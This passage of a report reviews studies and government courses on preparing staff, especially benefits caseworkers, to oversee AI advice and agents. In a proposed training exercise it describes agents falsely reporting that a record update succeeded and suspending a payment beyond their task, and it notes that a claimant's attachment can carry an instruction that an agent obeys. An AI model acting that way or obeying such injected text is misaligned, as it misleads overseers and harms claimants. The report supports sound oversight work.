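| Dell'Acqua and colleagues: half-hour overview | Slightly better work where GPT-4 was good, and probably more mistakes where it was bad | More reliance |
| Pinski and colleagues: reading about AI | People delegated more to an AI that was mostly helpful | More reliance |
| Puppart and Aru: four-minute text | Students rejected more right answers, and perhaps slightly more wrong ones | More suspicion |
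| Chiang and Yin: caution about unfamiliar data | People relied less on wrong advice | More suspicion or better discernment |
| Morrill and Noetel: five-minute text | People made fewer mistakes of both kinds | Better discernment |
| Qazi and colleagues: 20 hours of training | Trained doctors still did worse with flawed advice | Unknown, for lack of an untrained group |

The plan for the programming experiment suggests how knowledge of AI could produce a useful kind of mistrust. A programmer might ask an AI for code that reads a data file without showing it the file. The AI guesses the column names, and the code fails. A programmer who doesn't know why may conclude that the AI is bad at programming and ignore its next suggestion, even if it is right. A more knowledgeable programmer would see that the AI lacked information, reject the guess, and trust the next suggestion if the AI had what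 it needed.

The planned experiment would test whether AI literacy makes programmers more discerning about advice, by giving them bad advice on one task and good advice on the next. If it does, it could also help an official judge an agent's refusals. Knowing that an agent can't take account of a letter it never opened, she would check which records it had read before deciding how far to trust its refusal. This would lead her to doubt some refusals and accept others.

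### People who already know about AI

Other studies compare people who know more about AI with people who know less, without teaching them anything. Puppart and Aru cite two with encouraging results. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched an AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to show less over-reliance and less under-reliance.

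Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a less encouraging study, led by researchers in Finland. About 500 people did logical reasoning tasks from the American law school admission test, half of them with ChatGPT. ChatGPT improved its users' results, but they overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates. People who considered themselves more AI literate overestimated their performance more. Most participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question.

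None of these studies can show what a course would do, because the researchers did not control who knew about AI. Clinicians who are familiar with machine learning may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how much research they read. In the Finnish study, participants rated both their own literacy and their own performance. People who rate themselves generously on one may do the same on the other, which alone could produce the link between literacy and overconfidence.

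Self-ratings of AI knowledge may be a poor measure of skill. Clerc and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 and found that these ratings did not predict how well the pupils solved problems with a chatbot.

Overconfidence is also different from over-reliance. A person may think she got 17 questions right when she got 13, and still have rejected most of the AI's wrong answers. The Finnish result is therefore weak evidence that training makes people oversee an agent badly.

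### Why the overview may have backfired

Candelon and colleagues wondered whether the consultants did worse because the training had made them overconfident about using GPT-4. Their faster times fit this idea, since people who feel they have mastered a tool may check its work less. But anyone who accepts more of the model's answer will finish sooner, whatever the reason, so the times can't show that overconfidence was the cause. On the shoe tasks, where the training should have inspired just as much confidence, the trained consultants were no faster than the untrained ones who used GPT-4.

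Puppart and Aru measured confidence more directly, by asking students after each puzzle how sure they were of their answer. Those who had read the longer text averaged 3.58 out of 5 and the others 3.67, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also took about the same time to decide. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that overconfidence leads to extra reliance, because being sure of an answer is different from being sure of one's skill with ChatGPT. These students had also become more suspicious, so there was no extra reliance to explain.

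Other explanations are possible, including chance. Wrong recommendations from trained consultants were no more coherent than those from untrained consultants with GPT-4, which counts against the explanation that the overview taught consultants to write prompts that produced better-argued wrong answers.

Practice may have misled the trained consultants, who had tried GPT-4 on a case they had already solved. If its answer matched theirs, they had a fairly good reason to trust it on the next case, which looked much the same. But two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can differ greatly for an AI, with one easy and the other beyond its ability. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this the "jagged technological frontier". A consultant could therefore have generalised sensibly from the first case and still been wrong to trust GPT-4 on the second.

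Or the course may have worked as an endorsement. The firm had just spent half an hour showing its consultants how best to use GPT-4 for their task. A caution not to rely on the tool may have little effect when the rest of the session implies that it suits the job. This explanation should concern a government department more than the others, because the department that teaches the course will usually have bought the agent.

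How a lesson presents AI can change what people believe about it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions. A second experiment with 604 people repeated this result, but the videos' effects on how much people relied on a model's answers were less straightforward than their effects on belief.

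Misleading practice and implied endorsement both seem at least as plausible as overconfidence. A new trial could distinguish between these explanations by asking consultants, just before the clothing case, how good they are at using GPT-4 and how likely its answer is to be right. The course should raise the first rating if overconfidence is to blame, and the second if endorsement is. To test the effect of practice, the researchers could let some people try the model on a case it gets right and others on a case it gets wrong, then tell them whether it was right. They could also show everyone the same prepared answer, so that differences in prompting wouldn't affect the results.

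### How much these trials can tell an office

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference $\delta$ between two groups, a trial needs roughly

$$n=\frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The share of wrong answers that a student accepted varied with a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. To detect a 10-point fall, Puppart and Aru would have needed about 135 students in each group, and they had 19 and 17. Dell'Acqua and colleagues would have needed about 320 consultants in each GPT-4 group to be reasonably sure of detecting the gap they saw, and they had fewer than 130. Large departments have enough staff to run a trial of that size when they introduce a course, if they train half of the staff a few months before the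 rest.

The models are also old. The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and the students and doctors used GPT-4o. A current model would probably solve all eight of the students' puzzles. The results are still relevant because they concern how people respond to wrong advice, which current models still sometimes give. But the mistakes are now rarer and harder to spot, so knowing in general that AI makes mistakes may help people even less in finding them.

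Courses also go out of date as models improve. The Estonian text taught students that ChatGPT makes mistakes in simple sums and logic problems, which was good advice in 2024. A caseworker who learned this then might now spend her time redoing the agent's arithmetic and have none left to check the date it started from. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model may be able to do a task that earlier models could not. An office that teaches its staff where an agent fails would have to retest the agent and revise the course each time the supplier changed the model.

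Knowledge of the work itself lasts longer. In the clothing case, consultants who had solved the earlier, similar case were about 11 percentage points more likely to choose the right brand, and those who had been with the firm for more than a year were about 12 points more likely. Both figures are correlations and include people who worked without AI, so they don't measure skill at overseeing it. Still, each is about as large as the apparent harm from the overview. A benefits office with a day for training might gain as much from teaching the rules on overpayments as from explaining how language models work.

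Explanations of AI may help more when officials oversee agents, because an official who understands how an agent works has a better idea of where to look. If she knows that the model writes the final report but separate software keeps the action log, she has a reason to open the log. Knowing that a line in a claimant's attachment can act as an instruction also gives her a reason to check what the agent did after reading it. Participants in the trials of chatbots and simpler advice software had no such record to check, only the advice and the materials for the task. An office could test this fairly cheaply by teaching these facts to half of its caseworkers and recording who opens the log and what they find there.

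## Trials of practice with errors, warnings and required checks

Besides explaining AI to its caseworkers, an office can prepare them to oversee an agent by having them practise on faulty work, warning them that the agent makes mistakes, or changing the task so that they have to look at the evidence before they approve a letter. Researchers have tried all three methods, mostly on students and people recruited online.

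### Practice on a system that fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated assistant raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers told all the students that the assistant could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training, and the researchers gave the students feedback on which faults they had detected.

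The students then worked for 100 minutes. The assistant handled the first nine faults correctly and stayed silent about the tenth. Of the students who had only been told that it could fail, 80% missed this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it fail during practice. When it stayed silent again three faults later, the gap had nearly closed (22% and 18%), presumably because both groups had now seen it fail. For the last fault, the assistant gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had seen it fail during practice did no better than the others.

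So practice helped only with the kind of failure the students had practised on. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse pattern. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the assistant had missed. Both experiments were very small, but their results are consistent with each other.

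A benefits agent can send a letter with the wrong date, or do nothing when a claimant reports that her daughter has moved out. A caseworker who has practised only on faulty letters may never look for letters the agent should have written but didn't.

Looking up the evidence isn't always enough either. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This conclusion fits the results for wrong diagnoses but seems too sweeping for missed faults, where two failures during training made a large difference.

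### Practice that taught nothing

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a more elaborate exercise on 234 people, who judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests. An AI gave advice that was right for eight reviews in ten, and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Between two rounds of ten reviews, 177 participants "debugged" the AI on eight more. For each one, they corrected the AI's highlights, decided whether its advice was right, and then saw the answer. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

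The exercise did not help. Participants who did it judged 67% of the reviews correctly beforehand and 63% afterwards. When the AI disagreed with their first answer and was right, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% after it. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 64% of the time before and 61% after. These rates give an oversight quality for disagreements of about 0.02 before and −0.09 after, both close to what they would have scored by tossing a coin. The exercise may not have caused the decline, because the changes did not differ significantly from those in the group that skipped it.

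One likely problem is that the AI was wrong about half the reviews in the exercise but only a fifth of those in the main task. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing that it was right about six times in ten, and the exercise gave them another reason to do so. He and colleagues also suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. A more basic problem may be that participants had nothing to check the advice against, since a hotel review doesn't show whether its author stayed there, whereas a caseworker can open the claimant's message.

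### A workshop and a role-play

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop in a French school. The pupils, aged 13 to 15, learned how language models work and fail, and discussed common faults in the models' answers. They then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt if necessary.

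Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
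| $d'$ for telling good prompts from poor ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average mark (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The trained pupils rejected more poor prompts without rejecting many more good ones, but the difference between the groups in how well they told good prompts from poor ones ($d'$) wasn't statistically significant. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. The evidence is firmer that trained pupils became better at judging the chatbot's answers, since their verdicts depended more on whether the prompt had been good enough to produce a correct answer. Practice also seems to have made them better at acting on their doubts. Untrained pupils did worse work when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they accepted one, but trained pupils did not.

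The main weakness is that the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the trained pupils may simply have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The workshop combined explanation with practice, and the trial can't show which helped. A poor prompt is most like a vague instruction to an agent, so the result is more relevant to setting an agent's task than to checking the letters it writes.

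In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues tested a different kind of practice, in which some of their 274 participants played the part of a chatbot and acted out the stages of its training, from predicting the next word to choosing between two answers according to a reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel.

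The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had done the role-play, though the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about 66%. Success was lower in all three situations, including the appeal for a children's charity, so the participants seem mainly to have become more cautious. They may also have become more discerning. Among people who paid at all, those who had done the role-play gave more to the charity than the others ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61), but these averages leave out everyone who refused and come from small groups. The exercise might help an official hold her ground when an agent argues with her, but the study did not test whether participants could tell when the chatbot was wrong.

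Longer professional training may also make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI without making them less likely to reject right advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but the cadets were not correspondingly more likely to follow right advice. Because the study compared existing groups, the difference may reflect who gets into West Point more than what they learn there.

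### Warnings

A warning is the easiest of these measures to introduce, and Vicente and Matute (2026), of the University of Deusto in Spain, tested it under fairly favourable conditions in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In three experiments, people classified pictures of invented tissue samples by whether each had more dark or light cells. An AI labelled each of the first 60 samples. It always mislabelled those with one particular mix of colours, which made up a sixth of the total, and labelled the rest correctly. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

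In the first experiment, the warning was that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. In the other two, it was a general statement that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| | Warned, with AI | Not warned, with AI | Warned, after AI | Not warned, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (175 students) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
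| Experiment 2 (198 people) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Experiment 3 (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Where the warning worked, it seems to have helped participants tell the AI's correct labels from its mistakes. In the first experiment, warned participants copied fewer of the mistakes and did about as well as the others on samples the AI labelled correctly. They could do this because anyone who looked carefully at the cells could see when a label was wrong.

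The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning's effect while the AI was on shrank from 13 percentage points to 3, which could easily be chance. The experiment also included people who had no AI, and they misclassified only 4% of these samples. Across all 60 samples, people with the AI did worse than people without it, making mistakes on about 6% compared with about 3%.

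After the AI was turned off, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used it, but the unwarned group did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people. However, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for this is weak.

Ignorance of the AI's faults can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, more than four in five participants with the AI said they had noticed mistakes, whether or not they had seen a warning. Those who had noticed estimated its error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%, but still copied many of its mistakes. Similarly, a caseworker may know her agent's error rate and still approve the letter dated 5 March.

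The wording of a warning may matter a little. Students who were told that the AI was 80% right misclassified 20% of the samples it got wrong, while those who were told that it was 20% wrong misclassified 13% of them. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Reminders, highlights and hints

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared a warning with two ways of making people work harder for an answer. The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw plain advice. Others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, advice with the uncertain words highlighted in red, or advice that led up to an answer without stating it.

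For the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. The table covers the cases in which the advice disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Logic questions | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Oversight quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% | 0.10 |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | 0.27 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 42% | 0.21 |

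All three changes led people to reject more wrong advice, but highlighting words and withholding the answer also seem to have led them to reject more correct advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between rejecting wrong advice and accepting correct advice, and none of the changes did so in the jar task. When people had to do the last step of the estimate themselves, many ignored the advice, whether it was correct or wrong.

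The evidence is too limited to rely on a one-line reminder alone. The reminder worked on one of two tasks, in a study that lasted about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that appears every time. They also found that on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

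Doctors and pilots have long used compulsory checks, such as checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules that they must consider an alternative. Researchers call these "cognitive forcing functions" because they make people think when they might otherwise act on habit. One version requires people to commit to an answer before they see the software's answer.

The best-known test of cognitive forcing functions for AI advice is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in single-decision tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. An office that chose a design based on staff preferences might well reject an effective one.

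Later tests have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing measures all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need such measures most. Bo and colleagues did not test the effect of deciding first, because all their participants did so, but people given plain advice still adopted 56% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. Committing to an answer doesn't make people stick to it, at least when the question is hard and they have little reason to trust themselves.

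Deciding first should work better if the caseworker reopens the file whenever she and the agent disagree. Suppose she works out 1,000 cases alone and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the agent is right. If she rejects every letter that differs from her own answer, her oversight quality is 0.80. If she instead reopens the file each time and settles the question correctly, she still stops 90% of the wrong letters but blocks no right ones, so her score is 0.90.

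But she has now done 1,000 cases by hand, and the agent has saved her little except typing. It would be quicker for her to decide only the fact that the result depends on. The software could show her the claimant's message first and ask for the date of the move, then reveal the letter. If she enters 3 May and the letter uses 5 March, she knows to check the date. If she also reads "3/5" as 5 March, the check will miss the mistake, so the form should let her mark a date as unclear.

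An office should also consider how much effort it takes to object. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they thought well of AI. Many offices may unintentionally discourage corrections in the same way, if approving a letter takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. Requiring a short entry for either choice, such as the date and where the reviewer found it, would keep approval from being the easier option.

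### Better results from agreeing more often

Changing what people see can improve their results without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave advice based on the photographs and technical details, and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this advice. Others also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the details, a written explanation, or both.

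| | Overall advice only | Separate conclusions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Oversight quality | 0.12 | 0.13 |

People with the fuller display made more correct decisions, mainly because they agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. They were hardly any better at telling when it was wrong, and they let more of its mistakes through. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have got 75% right, more than either group. A manager who saw only the first row would probably buy the fuller display without knowing this.

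The separate conclusions had an effect only when they agreed with each other. Participants then trusted the overall advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was no sign of accuracy. When the two conclusions conflicted, participants' decisions didn't change. In ordinary use, agreement may be a sign of accuracy, so relying on it can be reasonable. An office that shows caseworkers a second AI's verdict should still test whether it makes them look harder at disagreements or only reassures them when the two systems agree.

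This study tested displays and explanations, not a compulsory check. Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each car before deciding, and that didn't make them good at spotting bad advice. A timer on the approve button would make a caseworker wait, but she might not spend that time thinking about the case.

### What happens to unaided skill

Most of these trials ended within minutes of the lesson or warning, so they can't show whether the effect lasted. The longest study here followed people for four weeks, but it measured the effects of using AI, not training. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) had 67 people judge news headlines with pictures, half of them fabricated. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and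 then judged new items alone.

The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average while they were using it, but they did not learn to manage without it. On the new items after the conversation, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the final session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from fabricated news that they mistook for real.

The evidence that AI eroded their skill is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks. That could be chance, since the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues suggest that part of the larger decline comes from short-term dependence or tiredness straight after the conversation. The study also had no group that judged headlines for four weeks without AI, so it can't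 rule out that people were simply bored by the third session.

The way the chatbot helped may have mattered. Participants tended to be better at spotting fabricated news before they used the AI if their conversations included more guiding questions, and worse if the chatbot gave away the answer at the start. These are correlations, and the chatbot may have behaved differently with more skilled participants. Still, they suggest that during training an office could try having the agent ask "which date does the message give?" before it offers its own reading.

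The Deusto experiments show a smaller version of the same problem. Unwarned participants in the third experiment picked up the AI's characteristic mistake. Minutes after the researchers switched the AI off, they still made that mistake on 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. If an agent regularly misapplies a rule about savings, the caseworker who approves its letters all week may begin to misapply the rule too, and she will then be unable to catch the error.

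### Comparing cost, effect and duration

| | Cost | What improved | How long researchers followed the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | A few hours for each person, plus the work of preparing realistic cases | Detection of failures like those practised, and better follow-up questions, but nothing in the hotel review exercise | Two days at most |
| Warnings | Almost nothing | People copied fewer mistakes in some experiments but not in others | Minutes |
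| Required checks and added effort | Time on every case, and some irritation | People accepted less wrong advice in some tests, often at the price of rejecting more right advice | A single sitting |

Practice looks the most promising of the three for improving discernment, although the evidence comes from a few small or imperfect trials. Its benefit also seems to depend on people having something to check. Half an hour's instruction in using GPT-4 probably made the Boston consultants worse at a task that GPT-4 got wrong, so how people spend training time matters as much as the amount.

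Required checks don't depend on anyone remembering a lesson, because the software imposes them each time, but they take time. If a caseworker reviews 60 letters a day and each check takes 30 seconds, she spends half an hour a day on checks, or about 110 hours over a working year of 220 days. A two-hour workshop takes less time than a week of these checks. It would make sense to require checks only for letters that demand money or stop a payment, and to use practice to prepare her for the rest. A warning is easy enough to add as well, but offices shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

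### A short exercise for benefits officers

The following exercise is an inference from what seems to have helped or failed in these studies, none of which tested it. It would take about half a day and run on a copy of the system that can't send anything to claimants, using closed cases for which the office already knows the right answer.

In the first hour, each officer would review 12 pieces of the agent's work, half of them faulty. Before opening each one, she would read the claimant's message and write down what she thinks should happen. She would then approve or reject the work, point to the evidence for her decision, and learn at once whether she was right. The feedback should cover correct work she rejected as well as mistakes she missed, or she may learn only to be suspicious. The trainer should also explain that the real agent makes mistakes far less often than the exercise suggests.

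The faults should be of several kinds, because the spacecraft students improved only at what they had practised.

| Planted in the exercise | Where the officer can find out |
|---|---|
| The agent reads "3/5" as 5 March | The claimant's message |
| The agent does nothing about a change that a claimant reported | The inbox, compared with the action log |
| A refusal ignores a letter about a late benefit payment | The file, and a second request with the question reversed |
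| The agent suspends a payment when the task was only to ask for payslips | The instruction, compared with the action log |
| The agent reports that it updated a record, but the update failed | The record itself |
| A letter asks for a surprisingly large sum and is correct | The claimant's message and the office's calculator |

In the second part, she would work through 40 cases with only four faults and no feedback until the end. This would be closer to her normal work, where errors are rare and people miss more of them as a result. At least one fault should be of a kind she has not practised on, to show whether she has learned to check or only to look for the examples in the lesson.

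Four faults are too few to grade an individual, because an officer who catches half of all faults still has a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four. But the office would learn a good deal about the exercise from the combined results of a hundred officers, especially if it trained half of them first and gave everyone the same 40 cases.

The office should repeat the test a month later with new cases, because none of the trials of practice followed people for longer than two days. It could also give each officer a few cases a month to decide without the agent, and compare her results over time. An officer whose results got worse would need more practice in benefits work, since another lesson about AI would not restore her ability to work out what a claimant is owed.

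## What governments' own training programmes have measured

Governments that have run AI courses have mostly asked how confident people felt afterwards. An office could learn more by testing a hundred benefits officers on planted errors, even though the courses have reached far more people than that. The courses are also short, often an hour or less, and mainly about using AI.

### InnovateUS and the American states

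InnovateUS, a non-profit that offers free courses to American public employees, runs one of the largest programmes. It has trained more than 250,000 people, though this figure includes courses on data analysis and service design as well as AI. Live workshops last an hour and participants receive a certificate of attendance, according to InnovateUS's *Workshops*. The self-paced course for leaders takes "just a few hours". The GovLab's *Reboot Weekly* quotes an Oregon official who recommends the general course, *Responsible AI for Public Professionals*, as a clear overview of generative AI with practical tips for using the tools and writing prompts.

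InnovateUS published its first large report on the results in October 2026. Two InnovateUS researchers, Lee Rainie and Gregory Porumbescu, introduce it in Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, and *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) gives the main figures. Between June 2024 and May 2026, InnovateUS collected 106,300 survey responses before courses and 67,002 after them. Just over half of the respondents had never used generative AI, and another 14% had tried it only outside work. Among those who did not use it, 19% were unsure whether they were allowed to.

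After the courses, participants said they found it easier to think of practical uses for AI, and beginners reported the largest gains. This helps people who didn't know whether they were allowed to use AI tools. But InnovateUS measured only confidence and intended use, and acknowledges that it did not measure what participants later did at work. Rainie and Porumbescu say the next thing to find out is how the courses affect everyday work.

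The missing responses could also exaggerate the gains. Only 63 people answered the second survey for every 100 who answered the first. Suppose 63 of those 100 rate their confidence at 4 out of 5 and the other 37 rate theirs at 2, an average of 3.26. If the course changes nobody's confidence but only the confident people fill in the second survey, the average rises to 4. InnovateUS could rule this out by comparing the two answers from each person who completed both surveys.

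Rainie and Porumbescu cite the child protection worker in Victoria as an example of what can happen without training. The worker had no AI training, but that doesn't mean a course would have prevented the mistake, which anyone could have caught by reading carefully.

Pennsylvania, which has been cited as a success, trained 175 state employees to use ChatGPT responsibly. They reported saving an average of 95 minutes on days when they used it for drafting, research and summaries. All 175 had both the training and ChatGPT, so the figure can't show how much of the saving came from the training. It may also include time saved by not checking ChatGPT's output. An employee who saved 115 minutes on drafting and spent 20 minutes checking would report the same saving as one who saved 95 minutes on drafting and checked nothing.

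A pilot in New York State has a similar problem. According to Government Technology, 87% of participants had no previous AI training, and overall confidence in using AI rose by 36% by the end. But participants took InnovateUS's courses while also using an assistant built on Google's Gemini, and weeks of using it might have made them more confident without any course.

### Training for every British civil servant

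The British government's One Big Thing programme gives all civil servants a shared learning topic each year. The topic was data in 2023 and AI in 2025. The 2023 programme is relevant here because it included a test of knowledge.

The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) describes a plan for every civil servant to spend seven hours on data skills, starting with a 90-minute online course. Almost 220,000 people took part, 42% of the civil service, and the official platform recorded about 567,000 hours of learning, an average of about 2.6 hours each. Only 23% of those who registered recorded the full seven hours, though some people may have done more without logging it.

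In one business unit, staff answered multiple-choice questions before and after the programme, some on concepts such as averages and others requiring a calculation. The average number of correct answers rose from 6.3 to 6.9. Across the civil service, people's ratings of their own awareness and confidence rose by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. There was no comparison group, so these small gains may have had other causes, such as practice at the test.

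The topic in 2025 was "AI for All". *All civil servants to get AI training* (Horton, 2025) reports that the government wanted everyone to have a working knowledge of AI and to look for ways to streamline their own work. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) also mentions responsible use and gives a baseline for measuring progress, reporting that only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work. If the government measured success by how far that figure rose, a caseworker who confidently approved every letter would count as a success.

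HMRC's *One Big Thing*, a page for the tax authority's staff, describes the first part of AI for All as a 15-minute introduction to what AI is, how government already uses it and why it matters to their jobs. In National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*, HMRC reports that 13.2% of its staff had completed this general introduction. More than a third had been trained to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant by December 2025.

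The government does not appear to have published an evaluation of AI for All. Its annual staff survey is little help in evaluating the programme, because the two questions on AI cover time saved and expected changes to jobs. Dunton (2026) reports in *People Survey 2025* that 27% of respondents thought AI saved them at least an hour a week.

This year's topic, "AI in Action", is part of the curriculum of the new National School of Government and Public Services, which opened a campus near York in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026) promises AI training that ranges from cutting clerical work to cloud engineering. The school also promises to evaluate its courses "for real impact", though whether it does so will depend on what it counts as impact.

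Another British programme has aims closer to oversight. The UK government's *Accelerating AI adoption in the Civil Service* calls deskilling a possible major risk, emphasises critical thinking about AI output, and tells teams to check that the quality of their work is improving. It describes an approach to training but reports no results.

### A randomised trial of senior officials

The Cabinet Office has also run a randomised trial of a course, the Digital Excellence Programme, which trains current and aspiring senior civil servants online. The company Apolitical delivers the programme, and each module takes three to five hours plus a one-hour live class. The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* describes the consultancy ICF's trial of three modules, on data culture, digital culture and confidence with AI.

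ICF randomly assigned 158 volunteers either to take the modules or to wait until the trial was over. It then surveyed both groups about their attitudes, behaviour and intentions. The trained group scored 153.9 overall and the waiting group 144.8, a statistically significant difference. On the questions about AI, the scores were 51.6 and 48.2. The two groups did not differ significantly in how productive they said they were.

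Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a survey before and after a course. But 43 of the volunteers did not answer the final survey, leaving 47 people who had taken the course and 68 who were still waiting for it. If ICF put 79 people in each group, about 40% of the trained group and 14% of the waiting group did not answer. People who disliked the course or never finished it may have been less likely to answer, which would make the course look more effective than it was.

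ICF created the questionnaire for this trial, and nobody had validated it elsewhere. A more basic problem is that participants rated themselves. After several hours of hearing that good leaders embrace data, an official knows which answers sound right, whether or not she will do anything differently.

ICF recommended a full trial, which it thought was feasible but would need better measures, more participants and a higher response rate. This trial had a comparison group but no knowledge test. The Cabinet Office used such a test in One Big Thing 2023, though without a comparison group, so a better evaluation would combine two methods it has already used.

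### What nobody has measured

The table sorts the published results by what the evaluators measured. A dash means that the published accounts described above give no result.

| Programme | Satisfaction | Knowledge | Confidence or attitudes | Behaviour at work | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS | – | – | Rose, most among beginners | Intended use only | – |
| Pennsylvania | – | – | – | 95 minutes saved on days of use, by staff's own estimate | – |
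| New York State | – | – | Rose by 36% | – | – |
| One Big Thing 2023 (data skills) | People moderately agreed that it was relevant | From 6.3 to 6.9 correct answers | Rose by 0.13 points out of 5 | Small increases in reported use of data | – |
| Digital Excellence Programme | 60% found it relevant | – | Higher than in the waiting group | No clear difference in reported productivity | – |

The last column is empty because none of these evaluations tested trained staff with planted errors or audited their decisions. A department may have done so on a small scale or without publishing the results, but the big programmes provide no evidence on whether their graduates are better overseers. The knowledge column has only one entry, for a course on data, and the behaviour column contains only self-reports.

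A high score in one column does not guarantee one in the next. The Estonian students who read the longer text about ChatGPT felt they had learned more, but they rejected almost twice as many right answers. A programme could therefore score well on satisfaction and confidence while making oversight worse without anyone noticing.

Courses on overseeing agents are hard to find. InnovateUS lists no workshop series on the subject. The closest ones cover when automated predictions work and how to judge whether an AI tool improves outcomes. They would help an office decide whether to use an agent, but would not teach a caseworker to read an action log. New American diplomats take a module on which AI tools to use, the rules for using them, and ways they should not be used, according to Will. That is a sensible introduction, but it does not seem to cover supervising an agent.

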